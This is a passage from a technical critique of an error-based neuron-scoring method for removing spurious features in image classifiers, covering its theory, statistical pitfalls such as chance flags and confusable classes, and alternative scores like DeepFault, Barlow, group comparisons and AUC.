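In the synthetic experiment, the spurious dimension had a positive score even with absolute values, but only because its values, unlike those in the linear model, were not symmetric around zero.

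A ResNet-50 is closer to the raw columns, because its activations are nonnegative and taking absolute values doesn't change them. Adding a large enough constant to every activation in the linear model also makes them nonnegative, which restores the raw scores. The theory then explains why the top-scoring units for landbirds responded mainly to water. It also implies that a threshold of zero flags almost everything.

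### The sign of the head's weight

The score does not include a unit's weight in the head, which also affects whether the unit makes the network depend on the background. Suppose a land detector has $g_i = -0.5$ and a head weight of 0.4. It contributes −0.2 to the network's spurious weight, so it partly cancels the effect of the water detectors. The waterbird score still flags it. Suppressing it would raise the spurious weight by 0.2, at least until the head is retrained.

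We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and its head weight by −1 without changing any prediction, but this flips the sign of $g_i$. A unit that the waterbird score flagged then passes, or vice versa. Absolute values remove this ambiguity because $c_i$ and $g_i$ change sign together, but they don't show whether the unit adds to the spurious weight or reduces it.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind, which alter a network's weights but not what it computes. In a two-layer linear network, one can replace the hidden units with any invertible mixture of themselves if one adjusts the head to match. If at least one unit has a spurious response, some mixtures give every unit a negative $g_i$ and others give every unit a positive one. The waterbird score would flag all the units in the first case and none in the second, although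 the two networks make identical predictions.

Networks with nonlinear steps allow fewer such changes. Sign reversals still work with tanh units. With ReLU units, one can instead multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its head weight by the same number. This cannot turn a positive score negative, but it changes the score's size, which affects the SFit total and any threshold other than zero.

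### What training converges to

Lemma 1 is exact only when $p = 1$. The proof splits the training loss into one term for the majority and one for the minority, and finds the minimum of each. For a given spurious weight $z$, the best core weight is $1 - z$ for the majority and $1 + z$ for the minority. The network has only one core weight, so it can reach both minima only when $z$ is zero. Zheng and colleagues still minimise the sum of the two minima, then use the majority's core weight.

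The loss is simple enough to minimise exactly. Write $q = 2p - 1$, and let $V$ be the average squared core signal, $\mathbb{E}[(\beta^T x_{\text{core}})^2]$. For a core weight $k$ and a spurious weight $z$, twice the training loss is

$$V\big[(k-1)^2 + 2qz(k-1) + z^2\big] + \eta_{\text{core}}^2\,(1 - 2qz + z^2) + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2 z^2$$

The best core weight is $k = 1 - qz$, the average of the two groups' preferred values weighted by group size. Substituting it and minimising over $z$ gives the exact spurious weight:

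$$z = \frac{q\,\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2 + (1-q^2)V}$$

The extra term in the denominator is the penalty for relying on a background that sometimes points to the wrong class. It disappears at $p = 1$, where the formula matches the result Ye and colleagues had proved for that case. The table compares the two solutions for $V = 1$ and noise variances of 0.6 and 0.1.

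| $p$ | Spurious weight, Lemma 1 | Spurious weight, exact | Core weight, Lemma 1 | Core weight, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The gap between the exact spurious weight and the value from Lemma 1 widens as the core signal gets stronger. With $V = 5$ and $p = 0.95$, the exact weight is 0.33, while Lemma 1 still gives 0.77. A typical minority example would then be on the correct side of the boundary, even though $p$ is well above the 3/4 that Lemma 2 requires. The result still holds qualitatively, since the exact spurious weight is positive and grows with $p$ and with the core noise.

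The assumption about noise is also a problem. Ye and colleagues take the core noise in Waterbirds to be zero, because the labels are correct, and count the 5% of mismatched backgrounds as spurious noise. With zero core noise, both formulas give a spurious weight of zero for any $p$, yet real networks trained on Waterbirds depend heavily on the background. One could treat the difficulty of recognising a bird's shape as a kind of core noise, but that noise is in the feature, while the linear model puts core noise in the label.

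Large core noise also makes it riskier to keep the feature extractor fixed. Ye and colleagues proved that when core noise exceeds spurious noise, the features learned by ordinary training can be too poor for a retrained last layer to do well. The features contain little core signal, so the new head has to amplify it, which also amplifies the spurious noise. On Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer on features from before and after training. Training the features improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with correct labels but reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped. Zheng and colleagues assume strong core noise, and in that setting the features contain the least usable core signal for a method like theirs, which changes only the head.

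### The improvement theorem

According to Theorem 4.3, suppressing the flagged units and retraining the head brings the network closer to the unbiased one. Its proof keeps only the units with a positive $g_i$. In the bird example, this removes the land detectors and keeps every water detector, so the proof applies only to the waterbird score, not the merged procedure.

The theorem assumes that every unit's core response is about equal to its spurious response, $c_i \approx g_i$. Zheng and colleagues call this assumption mild, reasoning that a biased network has learned to associate the two kinds of attribute. In the proof, retraining leaves the spurious weight at $z^*$, and since the remaining units have equal core and spurious responses, the core weight also becomes $z^*$. The core weight's distance from its ideal value of 1 therefore changes from $z^*$ to $1 - z^*$, which is a large improvement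 if $z^*$ is close to 1.

The assumption rules that case out, however. Multiply both sides of $c_i \approx g_i$ by the original head weight $b_i$ and add up over all the units. The left side becomes the trained network's core weight and the right side its spurious weight, so by Lemma 1

$$1 - z^* \approx z^*, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad z^* \approx \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At one half, the core weight is equally far from 1 before and after, so nothing improves. Using the exact solution instead of Lemma 1 does not change this. The assumption then forces a spurious weight of $1/(2p)$, and the distance is $(2p-1)/(2p)$ both before and after.

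If the assumption is only approximate, small differences might add up over thousands of units. For $z^*$ to be near 1, they would have to add up to about 1, which is the entire core weight of an unbiased network. The proof would then need the same differences to stay negligible when it adds them up again with the retrained head, and it gives no reason why they should. The assumption also conflicts with the version of the score that uses absolute values, because a unit whose two responses are equal can never have a positive score there.

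Even if we accept the theorem, it describes a limited repair, because only the core weight changes and the spurious weight stays the same. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and call the unchanged spurious weight the best that last-layer retraining can achieve. That is true only if the retraining data have the same mix of groups as the original data. Their Lemma 3 gives the spurious weight for any mix, and it is zero when the correlation holds for exactly half of the examples.

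With both weights at $z^*$, the typical output for a waterbird on land is $z^*\mu - z^*\mu = 0$, so the network would get about half of these birds right. That is better than getting nearly all of them wrong, but far from unbiased.

### A network with two units

A two-unit example shows how suppression can still help. Suppose one unit responds to waterbird shape and water ($c = 1$, $g = 1$) and the other to waterbird shape and land ($c = 1$, $g = -1$). Let $p = 0.99$ and $V = 1$, with the same noise variances as before. Exact training gives the units head weights of 0.51 and −0.29 (first row of the table).

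| Head | Shape-and-water unit | Shape-and-land unit | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.51 | −0.29 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Shape-and-land unit suppressed, same data | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both units kept, balanced data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The waterbird score and its absolute-value version both flag the shape-and-land unit. Suppressing that unit and retraining on the same data moves both weights in the right direction. The spurious weight falls, contrary to the theorem, and the typical output for a waterbird on land rises from $-0.57\mu$ to zero.

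It cannot rise above zero, whatever weight the head gives the remaining unit, because that unit's activation on these birds averages zero. The suppressed unit would have been useful here, because with balanced data the head can give both units the same positive weight, so that water and land cancel and only the shape remains. But balancing the data requires group labels, which the method is designed to avoid, and it can waste data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes a procedure that randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this procedure would keep 224 of the 4,795 training images.

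Without absolute values, the merged procedure would do worse on this network than either remedy, because it would flag both units and leave the head with no inputs.

### What remains of the theory

The one-class formula is still a useful approximation. When most errors come from the minority group, units that respond more strongly to the misleading background should get higher scores for that class. This supports ranking the units and inspecting those at the top, but not treating zero as the boundary between spurious and core units in the merged list.

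Zheng and colleagues conclude from Theorem 4.3 that their method is guaranteed to outperform ordinary training, but the proof has gaps and does not establish this guarantee. Even so, the method raised worst-group accuracy in their experiments on both image benchmarks and both text datasets. Those experiments used nonlinear networks and retrained the head on class-balanced batches with a different loss, so suppression may help there for reasons that the linear model leaves out.

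## Units flagged by mistake

A unit can be flagged without encoding a spurious attribute. Its score can be positive by chance, it may respond to the defining shape of another class, or the errors that produced the score may have causes unrelated to the spurious attribute.

### Chance

Consider a unit whose activations have nothing to do with whether the network classifies an image correctly. Its two medians differ only by luck, so its score for any one class is positive about half the time. One positive score is enough for a flag, so every class gives the unit another chance of one. The scores for different classes come from different images, so for an unrelated unit they should be roughly independent. With $K$ classes, the probability of a flag is then

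$$1 - 2^{-K}$$

A unit that varies at random has a 75% chance of being flagged when there are two classes, and a 99.8% chance with the nine classes of ImageNet-9, a set of photographs on which Zheng and colleagues also tested their method. A useful unit that responds to the defining feature of one ImageNet-9 class and varies at random on the other eight still has a 99.6% chance of being flagged.

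The real rate must be lower. The ImageNet-9 network was a ResNet-18, which has 512 units before the head. If every unit were unrelated to the errors, a threshold of zero would leave only one unflagged on average, and no linear head could separate nine classes with one number. Yet the network classified 93.7% of the images correctly after the procedure. Some units may go unflagged because their activations are zero on most images of a class, which makes both medians zero. Misclassified images may also produce weaker activations in general, which would push most scores below zero.

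How far luck can move a score depends mainly on the number of errors. For $n$ activations with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the median is about $1.25\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the difference between two medians it is

$$\text{SE} \approx 1.25\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{mis}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{cor}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{mis}}$ and $n_{\text{cor}}$ are the numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on each group. At those rates, the network would misclassify about 41 of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, which gives a standard error of 0.21 standard deviations. Among 2,048 independent, unrelated units, the highest score would typically be around 0.7 standard deviations, so even a unit near the top of the ranking can be there by luck.

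The scores also become noisier as the repair succeeds. Once every group reaches the 92% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues report for their worst group, at most about 21 waterbirds remain misclassified, and the standard error rises to 0.28.

### A permutation test

A permutation test measures how often luck alone would produce a given score:

1. Take the images of one class and keep their activations as they are.
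2. Shuffle the marks "correct" and "wrong" among the images, so that the number of errors stays the same but their link to the activations disappears.
3. Recompute the score of every unit with the shuffled marks.
4. Repeat this $B$ times, and count how often each unit's shuffled score is at least as high as its real one.

The p-value is this count plus one, divided by $B+1$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in interpretability research, explains that adding one keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 with 20 repetitions.

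There are 792 ways to choose which five of the twelve invented waterbirds the classifier gets wrong, few enough to check them all. The noise unit scores at least its original 0.1 in 396 of them, exactly half. The land unit scores at least its original 1.1 in 120 of them, a p-value of 15%. Five of the twelve images have a high land activation, and it is not very unusual for three or more of those five to be among the errors by chance. Twelve images are too few to establish even a pattern that looked as convincing as the land unit's.

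Testing thousands of units also flags some by chance. A ResNet-50 with two classes has 4,096 scores, and about 205 of them would pass at the 5% level even if none of the units were linked to the errors. One solution is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, record the highest score over all units in each shuffle, and flag only units that beat this maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. Every unit must receive the same shuffled marks so that correlated units stay correlated. The test needs no further runs of the network because the activations are already stored.

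In the synthetic experiment, Zheng and colleagues suppressed the pure-noise dimension along with the spurious one, without explaining why. A threshold of zero would flag such a dimension in about three out of four experiments of this kind. Removing pure noise does not harm the classifier, but it does mean that not every flagged unit reflects a bias. Zheng and colleagues also did not test the effect of suppressing an equal number of random units, which is needed to find out whether the choice of units matters.

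Passing the permutation test shows only that a unit is related to the errors. The head computes its predictions from the activations, so most of the units it relies on, including those that respond to core attributes, will be related to its errors.

### Confusable classes

The network may mistake a landbird for a waterbird simply because the bird looks like one, and this raises the landbird score of a unit that responds to waterbird shape. Zheng and colleagues replied, using a blue-rectangle example, that in a well-defined task a unit biased for one class cannot be core to another.

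A classifier with a single unit is enough to test this claim. Suppose the unit measures how closely a bird's shape resembles a waterbird's. Its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 and means of 0.5 for landbirds and 1.5 for waterbirds. The classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the activation exceeds 1.0. Every bird belongs to exactly one class, and the background does not affect the decision.

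The classifier misclassifies 10.6% of each class because some landbirds are shaped rather like ducks and some waterbirds are not. The unit's median activation is 1.15 on misclassified landbirds and 0.45 on correctly classified ones, and its score for landbirds is the difference, 0.70. The procedure therefore flags the classifier's only unit, even though that unit responds only to core attributes.

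In a one-unit classifier like this, every misclassified landbird has a higher activation than every correctly classified one, so a single misclassified landbird makes the score positive, whatever the exact numbers. The reply therefore fails for core attributes that come in degrees, such as a coot's partial resemblance to a duck.

In a large network, a core unit may not be flagged if other units cause most of the errors. On Waterbirds the top-scoring units are mostly background detectors, but Zheng and colleagues' results for CelebA are less clear. The images that most strongly activated the three top-scoring units for blond people tended to have slightly darker hair or darker backgrounds. Darker hair defines the other class, so these units may partly represent a core attribute, although the heatmaps mostly highlighted faces.

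Comparing landbirds that share a background can separate the two explanations. At Liu and colleagues' accuracies, the network would misclassify about 124 of the 466 validation landbirds on water, and these can be compared with the 342 it classifies correctly. A unit that responds only to water should be about equally active on both sets, so its score should fall to nearly zero, while a unit for duck shapes should keep a positive score. A permutation test for this comparison would shuffle the marks only among landbirds with the same background. This requires group labels, which Waterbirds has.

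### Errors with other causes

The proof behind the score assumes that most errors come from the group in which the spurious attribute misleads the network. To check this for each class, the table multiplies Liu and colleagues' error rates on test images by the number of validation images in each group.

| Class | Group with the misleading attribute | Errors in that group | Other errors | That group's share |
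|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | on water | 124 | 3 | 97% |
| Waterbird | on land | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Non-blond | women | 418 | 58 | 88% |
| Blond | men | 96 | 313 | 23% |

The assumption holds for three of the four classes and fails for blond people. The network correctly classifies only 47.2% of blond men, but the validation set has just 182 of them, against 2,874 blond women. At the published error rate of 10.9%, the women would produce about 313 errors, compared with the men's 96. For men to supply half of the errors, the network would have to correctly classify about 96.7% of the blond women.

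Other networks may be even worse in this respect. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on the same task. On average, ten of these networks missed 62.7% of blond men and 19.1% of blond women. At those rates, a network would miss 114 blond men and 549 blond women in the validation set, so men would account for only 17% of the errors.

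This matters a lot for a score built on medians. Suppose a unit detects men very cleanly, with activations five standard deviations higher on men than on women. Men make up 23% of the misclassified blond people and 3% of the correctly classified ones, so both medians fall among the activations on women, and the unit scores only about 0.35 standard deviations. An equally clean land detector would score about 3.7 on waterbirds. A threshold of zero would still flag the detector of men, but it could easily rank below units that respond to dim lighting, hats or dark blond hair, if the misclassified women have those features in common.

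Liu and colleagues found a similar mix among the training images that their briefly trained first network misclassified. On CelebA, blond men made up only 9.4% of these errors, while blond women made up roughly three quarters. They suggest that this is because the blond label is rare, applying to only 15% of the training images. A network trained on few examples of a label learns to require strong evidence before predicting it, so it misses ambiguous images of both men and women.

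Some of the doubtful cases may not be errors. Delzer and Bender mention that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about gender on 23. The team also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. In 112 of these pairs, only one copy was labeled blond.

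The pairs contain 1,606 images labelled blond, so about 7% of those have a twin with the opposite label. If the same rate applied to the validation set, about 200 of the 2,874 blond women would get the opposite label if the same face were labelled again. A network that predicted the opposite label for half of these women would make about 100 apparent errors, nearly a third of the estimated 313. This estimate is rough because edits to a photograph can change how the hair looks.

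Wrong labels and confusable classes can also occur together. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 22% of the images in the "crane" class of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, show herons and egrets. Many show an egret species that has its own class in ImageNet. A network that recognises one of these egrets is right, but its answer counts as an error on a crane. If such images supplied most of the errors on cranes, the units for egret features would get high scores and the procedure would flag them, even though they helped the network identify the birds correctly.

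To check for this, several people could relabel the misclassified images together with an equal number of correctly classified ones, without knowing which are which. Rescoring the units without the disputed images would show how much the ranking depended on them. For blond people in CelebA, they would need to relabel about 800 images.

### Random networks as a control

Even a real link between a unit and an attribute may have little to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under a standard analysis, spots in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

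The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several combinations of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove the significance of these correlations, but not a second finding, that a simple classifier trained on the random activations could predict the sentiment better than chance. The classifier can do this because the words already contain some information about sentiment, and the random layers preserve it.

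*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore uses random networks as the standard of comparison. In one experiment, a classifier predicted sentiment from the trained BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Its accuracy was far above chance at every layer, but it was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from the results for 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. In another experiment, on the grammatical roles of words, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

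Features can have plausible explanations even in a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examined sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. In many settings, automatic ratings of how well these features could be explained were similar for trained and random language models.

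None of these experiments scored the units of an image classifier by its errors, but the same control would be easy to run. It would involve resetting the feature extractor's weights to random values, training a new head on its activations, and scoring the units as before. Lakes and forests differ in colour and texture, so some units in a random ResNet would probably respond more to one than to the other. If their scores, in standard deviations, were as high as those in the trained network, a high score would not be evidence that training had produced a water detector. The head might still rely on a high-scoring unit, so suppressing it could be worthwhile.

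Other controls would answer narrower questions, such as whether the water detectors existed before training on Waterbirds. Zheng and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so one could test this by attaching a new head to the pretrained network and scoring its units.

One can also replace the trained network's 2,048 units with random mixtures of them by rotating the activation vector and adjusting the head so that the predictions stay exactly the same. If a single unit carries most of the response to water, the rotation spreads that response over all the mixtures, and the highest raw score should drop sharply. If the score hardly drops, the response was already spread over many units, and there is no particular reason to call the top-scoring unit the water detector.

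## Other scores: error counts, failure trees and group comparisons

Zheng and colleagues score each unit by comparing median activations, but other scores are possible. Two older methods, DeepFault and Barlow, also start from the network's errors. DeepFault counts how often a unit is active when the network is wrong, and Barlow fits a decision tree that predicts the errors. If the spurious attribute is labelled, one can compare the groups directly, without using errors.

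### Counting how often a unit is active

Software testers use fault localisation to find the line of code behind a bug. They run the program on many tests, record which lines each test executes, and look first at the lines that run often in failed tests and rarely in passed ones. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this idea to neural networks. A unit takes the place of a line of code and counts as executed if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold.

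For each unit, the images of one class then fall into four counts.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | $f_1$ | $f_0$ |
| Correctly classified images | $s_1$ | $s_0$ |

DeepFault turns these counts into a "suspiciousness" score with one of three formulas from software testing:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{f_1/(f_1+f_0)}{f_1/(f_1+f_0) + s_1/(s_1+s_0)}$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{f_1}{\sqrt{(f_1+f_0)(f_1+s_1)}} \qquad\qquad D^* = \frac{f_1^{\,3}}{s_1+f_0}$$

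Tarantula compares the share of misclassified images that activate the unit with the share of correct images that do. It is 0.5 if the two shares are equal and 1 if only misclassified images activate the unit. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of misclassified images that activate the unit and the share of images activating the unit that are misclassified. D* cubes $f_1$, so it strongly favours units active on many errors. The exponent can vary, but Eniser and colleagues used 3.

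In the earlier example of twelve invented waterbirds, with a threshold of 0.65, the land unit is active on four of the five misclassified birds and one of the seven correctly classified ones. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.143) = 0.85.

| Unit | $f_1$ | $f_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_0$ | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 32 |
| Shape | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 8 |
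| Noise | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 5.4 |

All three formulas rank the land unit first, but D* ranks the shape unit above the noise unit, even though the shape unit is active on every correctly classified bird. Changing the threshold to 1.0 leaves the land unit's counts the same but lowers the shape unit's Tarantula score from 0.44 to 0.17. The noise unit is never active at that threshold, so its Tarantula score is undefined (zero divided by zero).

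Error counts can reveal an attribute that medians miss, such as gender among the blond people in CelebA. Most of the misclassified blond people are women, so even a perfect detector of men gets a low median difference. The table compares this detector's count-based scores with those of a useless unit that is active on every image, using the earlier estimate of 96 misclassified men and 313 misclassified women.

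| Formula | Detector of men | Unit active on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Ochiai | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| D* | 2,217 | 25,847 |

Tarantula picks out the detector because 23% of the errors activate it, compared with 3% of the correct predictions. Ochiai and D* rank the detector below the useless unit because it is inactive on three quarters of the errors. However, Tarantula can overrate units that are rarely active. A unit that is active on only one blond person, whom the network misclassifies, gets the maximum Tarantula score of 1 but an Ochiai score of only 0.05.

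The formulas also give different results on real networks. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that Ochiai and a similar formula called Barinel often select the same units, but that Tarantula selects different ones, particularly in convolutional networks.

Eniser and colleagues tested their selections on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They took images that a network classified correctly, altered the pixels slightly to raise the activations of the selected units, and measured how often the network was still right. They repeated this with randomly selected units, spread over the layers in a similar way. With ten units in one of the digit networks, accuracy on the altered images was 20% to 23% for the three formulas and 75% for random units. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula and Ochiai were again significantly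 better than random selection at finding units that could change the prediction, but D* was not. This may be because D* mostly chose units in the early layers, as it did in one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

These results show that the network's answers are sensitive to the selected units, but not that those units caused the original errors or that any of them responds to a spurious attribute. Eniser and colleagues instead interpreted a high score as a sign of poorly trained weights.

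### Trees that predict failure

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, which describes a network's failures with short rules.

1. Take all images of one class, or all images that the network assigns to one class, and mark each as a success or a failure.
2. For each unit, compute the mutual information between its activation and these marks, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty about whether the network fails. Keep the 20 highest-ranking units.
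3. Fit a decision tree to the 20 units, at most three levels deep. Each branch tests whether one unit's activation is above or below some value.
4. Keep the tree's end points, or leaves, that have a high error rate and contain a large share of the errors. In their experiments, Singla and colleagues required an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the overall rate, and more than 20% of all errors.

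The units usually belong to a different network from the one under inspection. Singla and colleagues took them from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret. The rules therefore describe the images on which the inspected network fails, but that network may have no matching unit to switch off.

In one of their examples, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the ImageNet training images labeled "purse". The tree split these images on a unit that responds to buckles. Among the images where its activation was below 0.364, the error rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64.1% of the errors. It follows that they made up about 47% of the purse images, and that the network misclassified only 21% of the others.

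The buckle unit would look harmless under the median difference. Its activations tend to be lower on the errors, so its score for purses would probably be negative, which Zheng and colleagues associate with core attributes. Singla and colleagues call the buckle an overemphasised feature, meaning that it is part of the object but the network relies on it too heavily.

The same thing can happen with a spurious attribute. The network was wrong on 20.9% of the images it classified as "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, and on 31.8% of those where a unit for dog collars was below its cut-off. A collar isn't part of a ridgeback, but low activations again go with errors. *NeuronTune* could find the collar unit only through other breeds, and only if the network mistakes them for ridgebacks when they wear collars. Mutual information is the same whether high or low activations predict failure, so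 Barlow can find the unit from the ridgeback images alone.

However, a tree does not distinguish between core and spurious causes. On the twelve waterbirds, it would split first on the shape unit, because the network misclassified all four birds with a shape activation below 1.0, and these make up 80% of the errors. The best split on the land unit also captures 80% of the errors, but with an error rate of 80% instead of 100%. Singla and colleagues leave people to decide whether a rule describes a spurious attribute.

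To measure how well a tree separates the errors, they average the error rates of its leaves, weighting each leaf by its share of the errors:

$$\text{ALER} = \sum_{l} (\text{error rate in leaf } l) \times (\text{share of all errors in leaf } l)$$

For the purses, the weighted average is 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.343, compared with 0.309 without a split. Another split can never reduce this average on the images used to build the tree, even if the new unit is pure noise.

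Singla and colleagues first used trees with one split. When they grouped images by label, the most important leaf met both requirements in 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they grouped images by prediction, it did so in 21%. With three levels, these figures rose to 90% and 65%. A deeper tree can combine attributes, such as a forest background and a weakly visible bird, but it also has more chances to isolate errors by luck. Testing the rules on new images would separate the two effects.

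### Comparing groups within a class

Labels for the spurious attribute make the comparison more direct. For a landbird, one can subtract a unit's average activation on land backgrounds from its average on water:

$$D_i = \bar a_i(\text{landbirds on water}) - \bar a_i(\text{landbirds on land})$$

A water detector has a large positive value even if the network classifies every available image correctly. This also avoids the problem with blond people in CelebA.

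Both averages must come from the same class. Suppose a unit responds only to bird shape, with an average activation of 1.5 on waterbirds and 0.5 on landbirds. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. Across both classes, the unit therefore averages 1.35 on water backgrounds and 0.52 on land backgrounds, so it looks like a strong water detector even though the difference within each class is zero. In the validation set, the difference across both classes is also nearly zero, because each bird class is split evenly between the backgrounds.

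In *RUNNER* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues used both kinds of comparison to reduce unfairness between groups of people. To equalize how often the network gives each group a positive prediction, they compared each unit's mean activations in the two groups, ignoring the true class. To equalize that rate among people of the same true class, they compared the means within each class and added up the differences. One task was to predict wavy hair from CelebA portraits, with gender as the sensitive attribute. If wavy hair is more common among women, a unit that detects it would show a difference in the pooled comparison, but not necessarily within a class.

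Holding the class fixed does not remove other differences between the groups. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so little besides the background should differ between a landbird on water and one on land. But blond men and blond women in CelebA also differ in hair length and make-up, so a unit that responds to long hair could easily be mistaken for one that responds to women.

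The difference in activation also leaves open whether the network uses the unit. With a linear head, one can find out by multiplying by the weights. Let $\Delta w_i$ again be unit $i$'s weight towards "waterbird" minus its weight towards "landbird". A water background then shifts the average comparison between the two class scores, for landbirds, by exactly

$$\sum_i \Delta w_i\, D_i$$

Each term is one unit's contribution to the shift, so a unit with a large difference contributes little if its $\Delta w_i$ is close to zero.

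### The area under the ROC curve

A difference between means depends on the unit's scale, and a few extreme activations can change it a lot. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids both problems. To compute it, treat every activation in turn as a threshold, and plot the share of images with the attribute that exceed it against the share without the attribute that do. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute has a higher activation than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half:

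$$\text{AUC}_i = P(a_i^{\text{with}} > a_i^{\text{without}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_i^{\text{with}} = a_i^{\text{without}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the unit does not separate the two sets of images. An AUC of 1 means every image with the attribute has a higher activation than every image without it, and an AUC of 0 means the reverse. Adding a constant to all activations or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the AUC unchanged, so unlike scores based on absolute values, it does not depend on where zero lies.

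*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) used the AUC to find the concept that best describes a unit. According to *CoSy* (2024), which compares methods of this kind, the approach requires images labelled with concepts, but not outlines of where each concept appears. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied the same measure to units in protein language models, and used 1 − AUC for units with mostly negative activations to also find units whose activations a concept strongly lowers.

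The table gives two AUCs for each unit in the waterbird example, one comparing images with land and water backgrounds and the other comparing misclassified and correctly classified images.

| Unit | AUC, land against water | AUC, misclassified against correct |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shape | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Noise | 0.53 | 0.57 |

With attribute labels, the land unit separates the backgrounds perfectly. When errors replace the labels, its AUC is lower because the classifier gets image 7, a bird on land, right and image 12, a bird on water, wrong. With so few images, the standard error is about 0.18, so the shape unit's AUC of 0.34 for the background is consistent with chance.

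An AUC computed on errors can also replace the median difference in *NeuronTune*. The AUC does not drop suddenly when the minority group stops supplying most of the errors. In the altered bird example, with images 10 and 11 moved to water, the land unit's median difference fell to zero, but its AUC would still be 0.71. For blond people in CelebA, a perfect detector of men would have an AUC of only 0.60, but that is more than six standard errors above 0.5.

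Even with group labels, an unrelated unit can get a high AUC by chance. If a validation set contained only 14 waterbirds on land and 252 on water, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.08, and the best of 2,048 unrelated units would typically reach about 0.77. With 133 birds on each background, the best unit would reach about 0.62. *Induction Meets Biology* measured a chance baseline directly by replacing the parts of a protein that carry a concept with randomly chosen parts and recording each unit's highest AUC over all the concepts.

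The AUC also doesn't measure how large a unit's activations are or how the head uses them. A unit whose activations separate the backgrounds perfectly but vary only between 0.01 and 0.02 may have no noticeable effect on the prediction, so it makes sense to report the contribution $\Delta w_i D_i$ alongside the AUC.

### Matching features to a shortcut label

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied a group comparison to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units, which often mix core and spurious attributes. They trained the autoencoder on the activations of the layer before the head. They then labelled each image in a small validation set 1 if it contained the spurious attribute and 0 otherwise, and selected the 1% of features whose activations had the highest correlation with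 these labels.

The team used two datasets, Waterbirds and ISIC. ISIC contains photographs of skin tumours, and a coloured bandage appears with half of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. Each validation set had equal numbers of images from all four groups, and the team tried 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per group. A "partial" version used labelled images from only one class, so 25 per group required 50 labels in total.

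This simple correlation works because the groups are equal in size. Ahsan and colleagues did not hold the class fixed in the full version, but in a balanced set the background is unrelated to the class. In the Waterbirds training set, where group sizes are unequal, a feature that perfectly detected waterbirds and ignored the background would have a correlation of 0.87 with water, so the selection would remove the most useful feature. The partial version avoids this because all the images share a class.

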